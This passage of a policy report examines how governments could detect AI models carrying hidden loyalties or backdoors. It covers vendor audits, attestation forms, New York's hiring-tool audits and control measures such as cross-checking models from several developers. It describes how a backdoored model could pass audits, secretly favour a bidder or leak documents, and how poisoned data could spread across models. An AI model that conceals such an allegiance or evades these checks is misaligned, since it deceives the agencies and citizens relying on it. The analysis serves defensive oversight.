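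The foundation expects some developers to welcome such audits, because they could tell an official who asked for a backdoor that nobody could insert one without detection. Audits fail too often to support that claim, but a developer could truthfully say that an outside team might find the backdoor, and the risk of exposure might deter the official. The foundation also suggests that independent researchers start now with the commercial models, which congressional offices already use.

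### Auditors inside and outside the companies

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, have agreed to hire outside auditors under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies are to hire the auditors by 31 December, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

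Whether these auditors look for hidden objectives will depend largely on what the companies hire them to do. An audit limited to internal controls would not reveal a loyalty already in a model's weights, and a company's leaders could choose an auditor who asked few questions. By early November, the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies' compliance, according to ABC News.

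A discussion draft in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would go much further by placing government evaluators inside AI companies, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) in the AI policy publication Transformer. Evaluators present during training could see undeclared data or an unexplained change to the weights, which an auditor of the finished model might miss. But they would work under a new regulator in the Commerce Department, so officials who answer to the president would have the closest access. The foundation's objection therefore applies especially strongly to this proposal. Congress could reduce the danger by having GAO staff work alongside the evaluators and see the same evidence.

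An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires large AI developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Federal officials would not control these auditors, but a state law is unlikely to give them access to a classified system. If the auditors check whether a developer followed its own published safety framework, they would look for a hidden loyalty only when the framework committed the developer to searching for one. A federal agency could require that commitment in its contract and ask for the auditor's full report, including the hash of the model's weights.

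## When does an assurance requirement turn into paperwork?

A requirement that a government places on AI vendors is only paperwork if a compromised model is almost as likely to pass it as a clean one. This can be true of any requirement, from a signed form to a full audit, however much effort it takes.

### Two tests for any requirement

Suppose 1% of the models vendors offer to governments are compromised, and 95% of clean models pass a particular check. Out of 10,000 models, 100 are compromised, and 9,405 of the 9,900 clean ones pass. How much a pass should raise a government's confidence that a model is clean depends on how many of the 100 compromised models also pass.

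| Share of compromised models that pass | Compromised models among all that pass | Chance of compromise after a pass | Chance of compromise after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 of 9,505 | 1.05% | 0% |
| 90% | 90 of 9,495 | 0.95% | 2% |
| 20% | 20 of 9,425 | 0.21% | 14% |

If 90% of compromised models pass, a clean model is only 1.06 times as likely to pass as a compromised one, so the agency learns almost nothing from a pass. If 20% pass, a clean model is 4.75 times as likely to pass, and a pass lowers the estimated risk that the model is compromised by nearly four fifths. If all compromised models pass, perhaps because disloyal vendors fill in their forms more carefully than honest ones, a pass very slightly raises that risk.

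These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the true rates for models on sale. But an agency can ask roughly how large the ratio is before it writes a requirement into a contract. It can't make up for weak checks by adding more of them. Even if the checks were independent, the agency would need 29 of the weaker kind to match one of the stronger, and more than three quarters of clean models would fail at least one of the 29.

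An assurance requirement also turns into paperwork when the person it is meant to catch could produce the evidence alone, because nearly every model that person has compromised will then pass. Whether they could depends on who they are. A chief executive can order changes to an access log that an engineer could not alter, but neither can fake a hash that the government computes itself.

### The secure-software attestation

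In 2020 investigators discovered that hackers had put a back door in an update of Orion, a network management program made by SolarWinds. Thousands of customers, including US federal agencies, had installed the update. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) describes the end of the reporting system that grew out of this attack.

President Biden ordered in May 2021 that agencies use only software whose producers attested to secure development practices, and OMB implemented this through memorandum M-22-18 in September 2022. Self-attestation was the minimum, according to Federal News Network, and agencies could require an outside assessment for critical software.

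CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form Instructions* (2024) required a software producer's chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, to sign an attestation. The signer attested "to the best of my knowledge" that the company secured the computers on which it built its software, tried in good faith to protect its supply of code, recorded where its code came from "to the greatest extent feasible", and checked for vulnerabilities. A deliberate lie could be a crime, but the company did not have to attach evidence, and an agency could use the software as soon as it received the signed form. CISA estimated that the form would take 3 hours and 20 minutes to complete. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA Finalizes Secure Software Development Self-Attestation Form*, earlier drafts required the chief executive or chief operating officer to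 sign, until companies objected that this was an undue burden.

A company in SolarWinds' position, with intruders it had not noticed, could have signed this form in good faith. A careless company could also have signed it with no one else involved. *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker, 2024) describes an earlier audit, from 2019, of nine Pentagon contractors under rules that relied on self-attestation. The contractors were missing many of the required controls, including some of the most basic.

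Biden tried to add verification in his last week in office. His order, published in the Federal Register (2025), acknowledged that some software providers promised to follow security practices and then left well-known vulnerabilities unfixed. CISA was to check a sample of the forms against the companies' technical records. The National Cyber Director, a White House official, would publish the results, naming the companies, and could refer failures to the Attorney General. In June 2025 President Trump dropped both the planned contract rule and CISA's checks, according to the National Law Review.

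OMB's director, Russell Vought (2026), then rescinded the whole requirement on 23 January 2026 in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*. He called the requirement "unproven and burdensome" and argued that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security, kept agencies from tailoring their own requirements, and did not address insecure hardware. Agencies may still use the form.

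In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, Steve Lipner replied for SAFECode, an industry group that promotes secure software development. He had not found the form especially burdensome, because any company with a mature security programme would already meet its terms. The form also gave vendors a single standard for the whole government, and he expected separate requirements from each agency to take more of their time. In *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster similarly predicted more uncertainty for vendors.

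OMB was right that the form was unproven, but the government had cancelled the checks that could have shown how many signatures were false. Lipner is probably right about the burden too, but his defence also points to the form's main weakness. Because the form asked only for a statement, a careless company could sign it with as little effort as a careful one.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

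New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers software that employers use to score or rank job applicants. The employer must have an independent auditor test the software for bias each year, must publish the results, and must tell applicants that it uses the software.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the rate at which the tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If it selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. By a common rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 may indicate discrimination. The city requires employers to publish the ratio but doesn't set a minimum.

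In the study *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for these documents and found 18 audits and 13 notices. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law. A tool is covered only if it has enough influence on the decision, for example because its score counts for more than any other factor, and employers judge this for themselves. Two companies could use the same software and reach opposite conclusions. An employer without a published audit might have no such tool, might consider its tool exempt, or might have kept a bad result private.

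Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results also had a reason not to publish them. The maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case based on a published audit could cost much more.

A good ratio can also hide discrimination. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports on a Stanford study that found hiring tools could pass their audits and still discriminate by race and role. Averaging can hide this discrimination. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for each of two jobs, and the tool picks 30 men and 10 women for one job and the reverse for the other. The ratio is 0.33 in each job, but 1 when the auditor combines them. A test of an AI model's political bias could fail in the same way, by averaging a few disloyal answers with thousands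 of ordinary ones.

Later reviews found problems with the audits themselves. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected 44 published reports covering 116 audits and found missing demographic data, unclear methods of combining results, and questionable test data. The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement up to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer protection department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

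The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since gained money, staff and a commissioner with a reputation for aggressive enforcement. Its record may therefore improve.

### Why the evidence was so weak

Both systems began with companies describing themselves. Governments rely on self-reporting even when they regulate their own offices. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that New York City depends on its agencies to say which AI tools they use. Self-reporting is cheap, and it may work fairly well if an independent party checks a random sample. Neither the federal government nor the city did enough independent checking.

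In New York, employers also decided whether the law applied to them. AI vendors have a similar choice when a contract requires them to report only "material" changes to a model.

The city's law bars auditors from having a financial stake in the employer or in the result. But the employer still chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope to be hired again next year. Certification laboratories have the same conflict of interest. Auditors also often can't examine the tool properly, because most employers rent their tools, and the companies that build them don't disclose the training data or inner workings. A government that wants better audits of AI models could assign the auditor itself, bill the vendor, and require access to the developer's records in the contract.

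Few people read the evidence. The city doesn't collect the audits in one place, so applicants have to search each employer's website. Consumer Reports' *New Research* concluded that job seekers could not be expected to find or use the audits. A federal agency could easily file a vendor's model card with the bid without reading it. It would help to name an official who must read each document and record what they decided because of it.

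Under the federal rules, an agency needed a signed form, an extension or a waiver to use a product, so a vendor that sent nothing could lose the sale. In New York, by contrast, saying nothing was often the safest choice, because the city waited for complaints and applicants who had never heard of the tool had no reason to complain. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about these tools to the city's hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the right department. GSA's clause for AI has some of the same weakness, because contractors supply many documents only on request. If an agency forgets to ask for them, neither loyal nor disloyal vendors will send them.

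### What paperwork is good for

The New York law did produce useful records. The Comptroller's staff could find 17 potential problems, and Gerchick and colleagues could study 116 audits, only because employers had published their audits. Such records can help an investigator years later even if nobody read them at the time. A signature also establishes who was responsible for a statement, which makes a lie easier to punish.

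Paperwork can even lower the risk of an implanted allegiance by exposing careless vendors. Suppose a fifth of vendors are careless, and 3% of their models are compromised, compared with 0.5% of other vendors' models. The average is still 1%. If only careful vendors can produce a full list of the people who could edit their training data, an agency that requires the list will halve its risk to 0.5% without examining any models.

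The requirement works only if careless vendors fail it. An agency would have to ask for the list and compare some of it with the access logs, because any vendor can sign a statement that the list exists. The requirement also offers no protection against disloyal company leaders, since they may run a very careful company.

### The cost to small suppliers

Contractors argue that heavy requirements drive small companies out of government work. Some costs are the same whatever the size of the contract. Schoemaker cites Pentagon estimates that a contractor would spend about $14,300 a year to assess its own cyber security, or $37,000 for an outside assessment and certificate, not counting the security measures themselves. For a company with $200,000 a year in defence work, the outside assessment would take nearly a fifth of that revenue. After contractors and agencies objected to an earlier plan,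 the Pentagon cut the number of vendors that would need an audit from 221,286 to 78,085.

Requirements also tend to spread beyond the purchases that need them. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement warned GSA that contracting officers might add the AI clause to contracts as a precaution, even when it was unclear whether the clause applied. The Coalition wanted officers to document, before adding the clause, that a language model would process government data. That seems reasonable and would create little work for the government.

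The argument is much weaker for the leading AI developers, which can easily afford an audit and are best able to plant an allegiance. An agency could reserve the expensive checks for them and for the most dangerous uses. Schoemaker recommends matching the amount of verification to the risk. Keeping small suppliers in the market also improves security, because a government with more suppliers depends less on any one of them.

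### Buying from several developers

Some measures limit the damage from a disloyal model even if nobody discovers the disloyalty. An agency can give a model access only to the files it needs, require a person to approve its most important actions, and keep a replacement ready. Banerjee and Aarne's defences include a related approach, AI control, which assumes that people may never be certain a model is clean and uses monitoring to block harmful actions while the model is in use.

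The most useful of these measures is probably to buy from several independent developers and have their models check one another. Two models could compare the bids for a contract separately, without either seeing the other's answer, and an official would look into any large disagreement. This would take staff time, and most disagreements would turn out to be innocent, but a model that secretly favoured one bidder could no longer decide the contract alone.

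If each model has an independent 1% chance of being compromised, the chance that both are compromised is 0.01%, and two compromised models might still serve different principals and disagree. But the chance that at least one is compromised rises to almost 2%. Buying two models therefore makes an agency safer when both must agree before anything happens, but less safe when either could do harm alone, for example by leaking secret documents. The agency should give the second model only the material it needs for checking.

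The calculation also assumes that the two developers' risks are independent, which they may not be. Developers collect much of the same public text, so one set of poisoned pages could end up in several models. If that accounted for 0.3 percentage points of each model's 1% risk, the chance that both were compromised would be about 0.3%, or 30 times as high as before. Larger models may not be safer. Banerjee and Aarne cite a study of 24 models in which the larger ones learned malicious behaviour from small amounts of poisoned data faster than the smaller ones. An allegiance could also spread when developers train models on one another's answers.

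Officials can also create a shared weakness. If the White House pressed every supplier to make its model more favorable to the president, the models might all give the same slanted answers, and an agency that compared them with one another would find nothing wrong. The agency would do better to compare them with copies that someone outside the executive branch had stored before the pressure began.
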